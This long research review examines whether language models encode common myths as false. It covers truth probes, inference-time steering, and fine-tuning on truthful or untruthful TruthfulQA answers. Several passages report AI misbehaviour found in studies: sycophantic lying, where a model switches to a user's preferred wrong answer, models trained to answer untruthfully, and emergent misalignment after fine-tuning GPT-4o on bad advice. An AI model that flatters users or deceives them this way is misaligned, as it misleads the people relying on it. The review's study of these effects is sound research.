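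The model then rescales its activations to a fixed length. After a correct pair, the activations contain little besides the prediction for the second subject, so rescaling magnifies that prediction and makes the model more confident. After an incorrect pair, leftover terms take up much of the fixed length, so the prediction is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that rescaling also lets a linear probe separate true from false at the first attribute in this model.

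In a slightly fuller version, where 99% of texts were true, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. This order supports part of the claim that teaching a model to stop repeating myths works only for myths it already represents as false, because the circuit compares the text with a stored fact and can't do so if the model never learned that fact.

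But the toy world contains no myths. Ravfogel and colleagues treat a subject's most frequent attribute as the true one and draw the wrong attributes at random, so no particular error becomes common. If "Save Our Ship" were the most frequent expansion of SOS in the training text, this circuit would probably store it and mark it as true. A large model might do better, because it could learn that sources repeating this myth are often wrong about other things, but the toy model doesn't test that.

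### Where probes stop working

Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a dataset about common myths, transfer badly to other datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained such probes on activations from Llama 2 7B Chat and tested them on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy fell from 82% to 54% for a logistic probe and from 77% to 51% for a mean-difference probe. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% on the same eight datasets. Some of these datasets involve summaries or story endings, where a wrong answer may be unfaithful or implausible rather than factually false, so not all of the drop concerns knowledge of facts.

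One explanation is the wording of TruthfulQA's answers. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues used a simple classifier to separate correct from incorrect answers in the newer two-choice version by six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It was right 68.9% of the time without seeing the question, and removing the negation count alone lowered this to 62.5%. Correct answers to questions about misconceptions are often denials. A probe trained on them can therefore score well by detecting denial, which won't help it on ordinary trivia.

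Training on more varied data helped probes generalize. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained probes on about 40 datasets and reached roughly 70% accuracy on unseen kinds of task, compared with 65% for asking the model directly. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, which suggests that the number of examples matters much less than their variety. However, TruthfulQA was one of the training datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how well a probe trained on other material would classify its myths.

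Probes transferred better between kinds of truth in a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested it on statements that were true or false by definition, as empirical facts, by logic, within a fictional world or as ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one of these five types worked well on the others, but they were close to guessing on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

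The first was sycophantic lying. The model answered a science or mathematics question, then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the second kind, which they call expectation-inverted, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. On this second test, the factual probes scored close to neither 0, the score expected of a probe that detects only literal truth, nor 1, the score expected of one that detects lying in this sense.

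When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types, it did well on each of them. They conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one type picks up a mixture of these. This helps reconcile the conflicting results, because two probes can fail to transfer even if a general direction exists that neither found. Still, the joint probe was trained on examples of both kinds of lying, so it might not catch a new kind. A general direction may also be better for detection than for control. In their steering test, it made the model slightly worse at favoring correct answers, while most of the specialized directions helped slightly.

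The probes' weakness at detecting sycophantic lies matters here because a model may repeat a myth to agree with a user. Chat training seems to make these lies harder to detect. Probes trained on factual types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes handled statements about one or two cities well but did much worse when the model had to count how many cities in a list of three or more were in a given country. Most myths require no such counting, so this limit probably affects few of them. The prompt is a more practical concern, because putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the truth direction considerably, and probes trained without the question often did worse with it. A probe trained on bare statements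 may therefore misclassify a myth that appears in a question and answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) took probes trained on simple statements and tested them on question answering. Poulis and colleagues describe the transfer to those harder benchmarks as weaker than the transfer to logical variations of the statements.

### Truth and popularity

The closest test of whether probes confuse truth with popularity uses beliefs from the past. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) pairs false statements that historical figures would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with false statements on similar topics that the same people would have rejected. A truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B gave the once-believed falsehoods an average score of −1.10 and the others −0.97. Statements accepted then and still true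 averaged +0.41. A second probe distinguished the two groups of falsehoods with 95% accuracy, but its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction.

So the model represents "people of that time believed this" separately from "this is true". This is encouraging, but it may not extend to today's myths, because many people still repeat those as fact, whereas modern books mostly discuss the aether as a discarded theory. An average could also hide individual claims that the probe scored as true.

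Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in each historical figure's voice. The once-believed claims then scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before, on a scale where plain false statements average 0 and plain true ones average 1. The model could speak as Darwin without coming to represent Darwin's errors as true. But 0.43 is well above 0, so a researcher who uses obvious falsehoods to set the cutoff between true and false could misclassify claims like these.

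Together, these experiments make it plausible that a large model represents medical and historical myths as false along a common direction, so training it on a few examples of one kind could also affect how it handles the other. They don't establish how many current myths the model represents as false, because none of them used a probe trained on ordinary facts to classify a collection of current myths one by one.

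If someone scored myths with a truth probe, a low score would be more informative than a high one. A probe that partly tracks likelihood or popularity will score myths too high, so a high score could mean that the model represents the myth as true or only that the myth is familiar. A low score would occur despite that bias, so it is better evidence that the model represents the myth as false, provided that the probe also gives high scores to the myth's negation and to true claims that sound like folklore.

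## Inference-time intervention: steering a model toward answers it already encodes

Researchers can also change a model's answers by steering it along a truth direction. This is a useful test of the claim about myths because the steering, like Chen and colleagues' vector for false premises, is the same for every question and so can't supply missing facts. If a steered model starts giving the right origin of SOS, it must have already encoded that fact.

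Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, introduced the best-known version of this method, usually shortened to ITI.

### How ITI works

For each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, small components that collect information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B, the model that Li and colleagues mainly studied, has 1,024 of them. ITI changes the output of a few dozen heads, in five steps:

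1. Label answers as true or false. TruthfulQA lists several true and false answers to each question, which gives 5,918 question-answer pairs.
2. Run the model on every pair and record each head's output at the last token. Train one linear probe per head on four fifths of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes and keep the top K.
4. For each of these heads, compute a direction θ of length one that points from false answers to true ones, usually the mean difference. Also compute σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
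5. While the model writes its answer, add α·σ·θ to the output of each chosen head at every token. The number α sets the strength.

Leaving out the layer's other computations, the residual stream x changes from layer l to the next as follows:

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_l^h [ Att_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + α σ_l^h θ_l^h ]

The sum runs over the heads h in the layer. P converts the residual stream into the head's smaller space, Att collects information from other tokens, and Q converts the result back. The last term is the intervention, which is zero for every head that ITI does not modify.

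After trying a range of values on 81 questions, Li and colleagues chose to shift the outputs of 48 attention heads (K = 48) by 15 standard deviations each (α = 15). This is a very large shift, but it affects only about 5% of the heads. The added term is constant, so developers can also store it permanently in the model's weights.

### The 2023 results

The probe on the best head classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly, while the probes on many other heads did no better than guessing. With 5% of the questions (about 41) to find the directions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1%. Li and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning and few-shot prompting on the same number of questions:

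| Method | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| ITI | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

The middle column is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to answer. In the multiple-choice test, the model gets a point if it assigns the true answer a higher probability than every false one.

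Li and colleagues also tried ITI on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They found the directions on half of the questions, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna.

Steering LLaMA-7B in a random direction raised its truthfulness by less than a point, so the intervention's gains depended on the direction chosen. The gains were spread across most of TruthfulQA's categories, but Li and colleagues drew their examples at random from the whole benchmark, which weakens this as evidence of rule extrapolation. The experiment doesn't show whether examples about health alone would correct myths about history.

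"Inference-Time Intervention" (ITI) also applies the same directions to other datasets without further tuning. The model had to give the correct answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so on Natural Questions ITI only moved the model from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

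### Whether the model already had the answers

Li and colleagues describe ITI as closing a gap between what a model knows and what it tells. They report a 40-point difference between the accuracy of probes and that of the model's own answers, but the two accuracies come from different tasks. The probe judges an answer someone else has written, and it would be right about 56% of the time if it called every answer false, because TruthfulQA lists more false answers than true ones. A model writing its own answer has no such baseline, so much of the gap would remain even if the probe had found no knowledge that the model fails to use.

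The probe's 83.3% may also overestimate its accuracy on new questions. Li and colleagues describe splitting the question-answer pairs at random, which would often put some answers to a question in the training data and others in the test data. A probe could then do well partly because the test answers resemble ones it was trained on. It may also use the surface cues in TruthfulQA's answers.

The multiple-choice scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that ITI releases hidden knowledge. If steering made the model rely more on what it represents as true, it should rank true answers higher. Yet when ITI was fitted on 41 questions, multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%, while guessing would give a little over 20%. Few-shot prompting reached 32.5%, and adding ITI did not raise that further. ITI did somewhat better when fitted on half of the benchmark, reaching 28.8% on LLaMA-7B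 and raising Vicuna from 33.3% to 38.9%. Steering therefore changed how the models ranked answers much less than it changed what they wrote.

One reason for the difference is that TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. Li and colleagues found that the model gave this answer more often as they increased α. It is also the benchmark's reference answer for some questions, so the "truthful" average that defines the direction probably includes some abstentions.

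Dividing the combined scores by the truthfulness scores gives a rough estimate of the share of answers that were informative. For LLaMA-7B with 41 questions, that share fell from about 97% to 89%, so abstentions could account for about 8 of the 17.5 points gained. For Alpaca, it fell only from about 99% to 98%, so abstentions explain very little of the improvement. Denials may explain more, since a plain "no" is a complete answer to many of the questions.

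Some of the new answers were probably correct facts that the model already had, but the totals don't show how many. They also don't show whether the model represented the myths as false before steering, and Li and colleagues did not sort the questions by this.

### The direction that reads truth best steers poorly

Even if a probe correctly classifies a myth as false, steering along the probe's direction may have little effect on the model's answer. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this in LLaMA-7B, where the probe's direction raised truthfulness to 36.3% and the mean difference direction raised it to 45.1%.

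Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined this more closely in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a series of directions that runs from a good probe to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is again the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w points along Δμ. As λ shrinks, w tilts away from Δμ, much as Marks and Tegmark described for logistic probes.

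Stronger steering changes more of the model's behaviour, so a fair comparison of steering directions has to hold the side effects constant. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much steering along each direction changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, and compared the directions at the same small amount of change. They scored steering on TruthfulQA by how much it raised the log probability of the true answer relative to that of the best false one.

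The best probes separated true from false answers with an AUROC of about 0.96. But at equal side effects, steering along the best probe's direction moved the answers only 21% as much as steering along the mean difference in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. No direction in the series clearly beat the mean difference. In a wider check that also covered sentiment and ten layers per model, the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did in 59 of 60 cases.

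Geometry explains much of this. Suppose that only the part of a push that lies along Δμ affects the answer. The effect of a direction w, compared with that of Δμ, is then

S(w) / S(Δμ) ≈ r · cos(w, Δμ)

where r is how much harder one can push along w for the same side effects. For the probes at the low-λ end, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and r was only 1.3 to 1.5. This predicts an effect of roughly a third on truthfulness, which is somewhat too high for Llama and Qwen and too low for Gemma.

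Gemma also behaved differently in a control experiment that used the same text format for probing and steering. The mean difference lost about two thirds of its effect, and the probe's direction steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference did. Still, the direction that worked best was nearer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. The transferred mean differences were less reliable, with 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own mean differences. The models therefore seem more alike in how a property can be read than in how it can be changed, although errors in the map may explain part of the loss.

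This makes failed steering hard to interpret. If pushing along a probe's direction doesn't correct a myth, the model may still represent the myth as false, because the probe's direction may be the wrong one. The same problem may have contributed to Davide and Collovà's null result, where removing a probe's direction corrected none of the 25 false premises. Successful steering also needs careful interpretation, because Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in probability that may be too small to change the answer.

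### Stronger steering on newer models

Newer methods steer TruthfulQA answers much more effectively than ITI, which does little for some recent models. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, replaced ITI's constant push with one that depends on the model's current state. Their method, A-LQR, measures how far the activation z already lies along the truth direction v and corrects the shortfall at each layer:

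u = (β* − v·z) K v

The method adds the vector u, β* is the target value, and K is a matrix that accounts for how a change in this layer will affect later ones. The part in brackets is a single number, and Kv is the same for every question. A-LQR therefore varies only the size and sign of u at each layer, so, like ITI, it cannot supply a missing fact.

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, also vary the steering direction. Their method, COBRAS, pulls the activation toward similar truthful training examples and pushes it away from similar false ones. In principle, this could carry over some content from a closely related training question, so a correct answer after steering is slightly weaker evidence that the model already encoded the fact.

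The two papers report these combined scores for truthfulness and informativeness:

| Model | New method | Unsteered | ITI | New method's score | Informative answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | A-LQR | 48.6% | 47.5% | 67.8% | 96% to 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | A-LQR | 46.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 97% to 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | A-LQR | 53.2% | 57.0% | 76.3% | 96% to 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | A-LQR | 55.3% | 53.2% | 84.7% | 97% to 98% |
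| Mistral 7B | COBRAS | 36.9% | 47.3% | 66.4% | 95% to 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | COBRAS | 43.0% | 53.6% | 68.1% | 98% to 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | COBRAS | 64.8% | 65.0% | 69.7% | 86% to 86% |

The result for Qwen2.5-32B is the most impressive, because truthfulness rose by 30 points with no loss of informativeness. Abstention can't explain that gain, although denials still could. But the same steering that made the model more truthful about myths made it worse at answering other factual questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. Llama 3 8B showed no such loss.

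COBRAS relied more on uninformative answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of truthful answers rose from 45% to 83%, while the share of informative ones fell by 13 points. Its accuracy on Natural Questions and TriviaQA stayed close to the best methods tested, which Dalili and colleagues take as evidence that the gains transfer to related questions. But COBRAS weakens or switches off the steering when a prompt looks unlike its training examples, so good results on other datasets may only show that it applied little or no steering there.

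The choice of heads also matters. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces ITI's linear probes with small neural networks that rank the heads by how well they separate true from false answers, and it scales the push to each head's score. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the original ITI lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%, while *REAL* raised it to 44.4%. Someone who had tried only ITI might have concluded that this model had no truthful answers to recover.

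Zhan and colleagues reached their highest multiple-choice score, 60.9%, by steering Llama 2 7B Chat with LoFiT, which learns the steering vectors by training on preferred answers. The model scored 28.5% without steering. LoFiT reached 59.6% with its own choice of attention heads, so nearly all of the gain came from training the vectors. Training could more easily pick up the wording of the benchmark's true answers than simple averaging could.

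Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, because they depend on which model judges the answers. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini as the judge and counted only 23% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's unsteered answers as informative. Dalili and colleagues used a different evaluation and reported 86% for Qwen2.5-7B.

In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned steering vectors into permanent weight edits. They measured how often a model gives a true TruthfulQA answer a higher probability than a false one. At equal performance on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, their method scored 9.8% higher than the strongest steering method they compared it with. Most of the edits for truthfulness were to a few attention heads, as in ITI.

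The formula for these edits makes the dependence on existing knowledge unusually clear. If a component has weights W and receives input h, the edit changes its output by

ΔW h = λ v̂ (v·Wh) / |Wᵀv|

where v is the truth direction, v̂ is the same direction scaled to length one, and λ sets the strength and sign. The term v·Wh is the component's existing output along the truth direction. Where this is zero, the edit adds nothing. Where a component already marks an answer as true or false, an edit with positive λ amplifies that signal, whether or not it is correct. If the components marked a myth as true, such an edit could therefore strengthen the error. Sun and colleagues did not test that case, and the steering vector may also contain things other than truth.

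None of these four papers sorts the TruthfulQA questions by what the model represented before steering, so even the rise to 84.7% is compatible with the weak or strong form of the claim, or with a model that has learned to deny popular beliefs.

### Steering when the errors are sorted

The closest test of the claim uses trivia questions. As in their earlier study, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (*HACK*, 2025) sorted errors by whether the model gave the correct answer in all six attempts or in none, and altered the prompts to make it miss some of the questions it knew. They then steered 48 attention heads along the mean difference between wrong and correct answers, much as in ITI.

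Steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model could answer, and 5% to 7% on questions it had never answered correctly, in tests of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with four kinds of prompt. In the notation used for myths, *k* averaged about 17% and *n* about 6%. The gap appeared in every model and with every kind of prompt, which supports the weak form of the claim for trivia.

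The result doesn't support the strong form, because *n* was above zero. Some of those corrections may be lucky guesses, and others may be facts the model encoded but failed to produce in six attempts. Simhi and colleagues assume that steering can succeed only where the model has the knowledge, and use the gap to check that their sorting works. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the experiment can't also independently test the assumption.

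The size of the gap is also hard to generalize to myths. As in the earlier study, the correction only had to undo the effect of an altered prompt, and a myth that the model repeats under every ordinary prompt may be harder to correct. The researchers computed a separate direction for each group, so they didn't test how a single lesson affects both groups. Steering also failed to correct about five in six of the errors where the model had the answer, which again shows that failure is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

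In a second experiment with sorted errors, Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward abstention instead of truth. They used 4,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset about people, places and works, and allowed the models to answer "I don't know". For each question, they took one greedy answer and five samples. If the greedy answer was wrong but at least one sample was right, they counted the correct answer as reachable. If none of the six answers was right, they called the error uncertain when the same wrong answer came up in at most two samples, and confident when it came up in at least four.

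Their direction pointed from questions where at least one of the six answers was correct to questions where none was. The model had abstained on most questions in the second group, so this "unknown" direction mainly separated questions the model would decline from questions it would get right. For comparison, they steered along a random direction with the same side effects on neutral text.

| Outcome of steering | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 3 12B |
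|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable errors corrected, "unknown" direction | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| Reachable errors corrected, random direction | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| Rise in abstention on uncertain errors | 44 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| Rise in abstention on confident errors | 5 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| Rise in abstention on correct answers | 7 points | 3 points | 1 point |

The "unknown" direction corrected reachable errors about as rarely as a random push did. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that these corrections happened because the answers were nearly tied and a small disturbance could flip them, not because the model retrieved the fact. There were only 71 reachable errors for Llama, 33 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. For Qwen and Gemma, a single question is about 3%, so the differences between the two directions mean little.

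These low correction rates are not evidence against ITI. Sadeghi and Becker were steering the models to decline to answer, so they had predicted that few answers would become correct. Steering toward truth might have corrected more of the same answers.

The sorting also misses some correct answers the model could have given. If a correct answer has probability p in each sample, all five samples miss it with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is 77% when p is 0.05 and 44% when p is 0.15. So some of the errors in the uncertain group were probably reachable too.

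The abstention results come from larger groups, of 83 to 576 questions, and are more convincing. Steering in a random direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by only 1 to 9 points, so most of the effect came from the chosen direction. Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering only the questions that a probe flagged as unknown. For the same loss of correct answers, this raised abstention on uncertain errors more than steering every question did, by 2 points in Gemma, 4 in Llama and 13 in Qwen.

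A myth that a model repeats in nearly every sample would count as a confident error under this scheme, although PopQA is not a collection of myths. If myths behave like PopQA's confident errors, steering toward "unknown" would rarely get the model even to abstain.

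## Fine-tuning on truthful answers: choosing between two answers the model can already produce

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so unlike a fixed steering vector, it can teach new facts, but only those in the training examples. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation of how fine-tuning on truthful answers can still make a model more truthful on other topics, and tested it on TruthfulQA.

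### The persona hypothesis

Text on the web comes from many sources, such as health agencies, newspapers and conspiracy sites. No source is right about everything, so a model can't learn what is true by following just one. But reliable sources may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call a group of sources with common features a "persona". Recognising the persona of truthful sources would help a model predict text in the same way as tracking whether the text has been true so far.

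In their notation, a persona λ generates sources, and each source θ generates text x:

θ ~ p(θ | λ),  x ~ p(x | θ)

A model answering a question has to infer the persona from the prompt. If there is one truthful persona T and one untruthful persona U, the probability of a correct answer c to a question q is

p(c | q) = p(T | q) · p(c | q, T) + p(U | q) · p(c | q, U)

Suppose reliable sources would answer the SOS question correctly 70% of the time and unreliable ones 10% (the numbers are invented). If the model gives the truthful persona a weight of 0.3, it answers correctly 28% of the time. Fine-tuning on truthful answers about other topics could raise that weight to 0.9, and the model would then be correct 64% of the time without learning anything about SOS. But if reliable sources also got SOS right only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy would stay at 10% whatever the weight.

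Joshi and colleagues hypothesize that a model could not become truthful about a subject if its training data contained no true statements about it. This resembles the strong form of the claim about myths, but it depends on what the training text contained rather than on whether the model represents the myth as false. For example, a model could have been trained on the truth about SOS without retaining it.

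### Predicting truthfulness from the question alone

If a model infers a persona from the prompt, its activations before it starts to answer should partly predict whether the answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca. They recorded its activations as it read each TruthfulQA question, let it answer, and had a judge model score the answer. They trained linear probes on half of the questions to predict the scores on the other half.

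The best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. The score here is an average over truthful and untruthful answers, weighted by how common each is. Since Alpaca answered about 39% of questions truthfully, a coin flip would score roughly 50%. The probe's score rose as the model processed more of the question, and a probe that also had access to the finished answer scored only slightly higher.

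Joshi and colleagues checked that the probe wasn't only detecting which topics Alpaca is good at. They tested it within the six largest categories, and it beat guessing in five of them. But 65% is a modest score, and they suggest the probe may be detecting the style of the question or a false assumption in it. A probe could also learn which questions are easy for Alpaca, which would not require a persona.

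A test on a newer model gives more direct evidence that context matters. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete simple statements about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct language was about 4.6 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Steering along the mean difference raised that probability again. The model therefore contained the correct facts but was less likely to state them after false statements. It might have inferred that the source was unreliable, or only imitated the pattern of the preceding statements.

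### Training Alpaca on true and false answers

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Alpaca on 80% of TruthfulQA, about 650 questions, and tested them on the remaining 164. They trained one copy on the truthful answers and the other on the untruthful ones. They also trained copies on the same number of questions from TriviaQA and from MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions, to see whether any practice at answering questions would have the same effect. They also tested every copy on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BigBench, after removing topics that overlapped with TruthfulQA.

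The table gives the share of truthful answers with 95% confidence intervals. Joshi and colleagues did the human rating themselves.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, judge model | TruthfulQA, human rating | BigBench, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% ± 7.4 | 31.7% ± 7.1 | 54.2% ± 10.7 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% ± 6.6 | 58.0% ± 7.5 | 59.4% ± 10.5 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% ± 4.5 | 6.7% ± 3.8 | 30.7% ± 9.9 |
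| TriviaQA | 24.4% ± 6.5 | 15.2% ± 5.4 | 45.3% ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 21.3% ± 6.2 | 49.2% ± 10.7 |

Truthful training has a large effect within TruthfulQA, whether a judge model or humans rate the answers. The human ratings are probably more reliable, because the judge model was trained on labeled TruthfulQA answers and may favor answers that sound like the benchmark's own. If training made no truthful answers untruthful, it corrected about 58% of the errors by the judge's ratings and 39% by the human ratings.

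Practice with the question format is unlikely to explain the gain, since neither control improved truthfulness and training on TriviaQA lowered it. But the controls don't rule out habits specific to TruthfulQA, such as answering "no", which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is often right. Training on TriviaQA teaches a model to name a person or place, which is the wrong habit for such questions, and unfamiliar facts in the training answers may also reduce truthfulness.

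Training also helped with categories left out of the training data. Joshi and colleagues left out one group of questions at a time: 104 labeled as misconceptions, 283 from specialised fields such as law and health, or 104 on topics such as stereotypes, conspiracies and superstitions. Each time, the model improved on the missing group almost as much as a model trained on every category. This is better evidence of rule extrapolation than results from a random split, because training on one kind of myth corrected another. But the same small team wrote all the questions, so a habit of denial would also carry over between categories.

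The model needed few examples. Training on 20% of the data, somewhere between 130 and 160 questions, worked as well as training on 80%. Training on 5% also produced a substantial gain, as did putting 20 examples in the prompt, though 10 were not enough. We would expect this if the examples select something the model can already do, but also if they teach it a simple verbal habit.

The result outside TruthfulQA is much weaker. On BigBench, truthful answers rose from 54.2% to 59.4%, a difference of about four questions, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. These totals fit two explanations. Alpaca might have had no usable facts about most of the misconceptions it still got wrong, in which case the persona hypothesis would predict little improvement, or it might have learned a habit that helps on TruthfulQA but on little else.

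Untruthful training clearly carried over to BigBench, lowering the score to 30.7%. This asymmetry with truthful training makes sense, because a model must know a fact to answer correctly but can give a false answer without knowing it. The untruthful copy's answers are also some evidence that Alpaca could produce two answers to the same question. On TruthfulQA test questions that were not in the training data, Alpaca's rate of truthful answers fell from 39% before training to 9.8% afterwards, so it must have switched from a truthful answer to a false one on at least 29% of the questions.

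There is no matching evidence for the corrected myths. Joshi and colleagues did not sort the test questions by what Alpaca represented before training. They also did not score informativeness, so denials and noncommittal answers could account for part of the gain. As with the steering results, the total doesn't show whether the weak or strong form of the claim is correct.

### Repeating the experiment on newer models

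The closest replications on other models use either a different training method or a different measure. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained three models on 326 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on 407 others. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 31.5% to 60.5% for Gemma 7B, from 28.4% to 58.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 29.1% to 56.7% for Llama 2 13B.

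Like ITI, LoFiT adds the same vectors for every question, so they can't hold separate facts for 407 new questions. Changing how the model uses information it already has is therefore enough to roughly double the score, though some of that information is probably about how the benchmark's answers are worded. Gemma still reached 55.2% with randomly chosen attention heads, which is higher than one might expect if only a few heads represented truth.

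Training on other data avoids teaching the model TruthfulQA's wording. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adapts DPO to favor factually correct answers and uses TruthfulQA only for testing. Its method raised Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, whereas standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. So training a newer model to prefer factual answers in general also improves its answers about myths, but much less than training on TruthfulQA itself. The comparison is rough because it involves different models and much larger training sets.

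Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, came closest to repeating the two-way training. She made "honest" and "dishonest" copies of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on correct or incorrect TruthfulQA answers. In four of the five, a linear probe perfectly separated the two copies' activations from the first, second or third layer onward. But fine-tuning changed the activations in an easily detected way whatever the training data contained, and the direction that separated the copies did little better than chance on paraphrased questions. The study did not test whether answers to new questions became more truthful, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Alpaca result.

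Other recent work confirms that a trait learned on one topic spreads to others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families to give unsafe or sycophantic answers about one topic, then measured how often they did so on others. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

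Here p_trained is the rate of the trait on the trained topic, and p_new is its rate on another topic. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. If α is 0 and β is 1, the trait is as common on the new topic as on the trained one. If β is 0.5 instead, a rate of 90% on the trained topic corresponds to about 74% on the new one.

For each pair of topics, the same line fitted all five models fairly well. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so weaker transfer came with weaker learning. Rates of sycophancy were about the same on new topics as on the trained one. Unsafe advice spread less, and even less when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers. β from medical to do-it-yourself questions was 0.63 after training only the first three layers and 0.37 after training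 only the last three.

These results support the persona hypothesis's claim that a model can learn a general trait from narrow examples. They provide little evidence about the role of knowledge, because a model can flatter someone who asks a legal question without knowing any law. But it can show truthfulness only if it knows the right fact, or at least knows that the myth is wrong.

The same limit applies to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one field at a time, from health to car maintenance. Training on any one field made the model give misaligned (harmful or ill-intentioned) answers to unrelated questions, and subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice. The experiment resembles training Alpaca on false answers, but it uses a newer model and measures misalignment rather than accuracy on myths.

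### An arithmetic world with reliable and unreliable sources

Nobody can easily check which sources a large model learned from or whether they form groups. Joshi and colleagues therefore built a small world in which they controlled the sources. They trained a four-layer model from scratch on equations of the form

a | x op y = z

where a is a token that names the source, x and y are numbers, and op is an invented operator. Each operator has two readings, one designated as true and the other as false. For one of them, the true reading takes the first two digits of x + x, and the false reading adds the last digit of x + y to the first two digits of y. With x = 57 and y = 36, the true answer is 11 and the false answer is 39. A truthful source uses the true reading at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful one at most 20%.

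The main experiment had seven sources, A to G, and four operators. A, B and C wrote equations with all four operators. The other sources used only the first three operators, so the model never saw how they would use the fourth. D used the false readings of those operators, G used the true ones, and E and F used a mix. The experiment tested which reading of the fourth operator the model would attribute to D, E, F and G.

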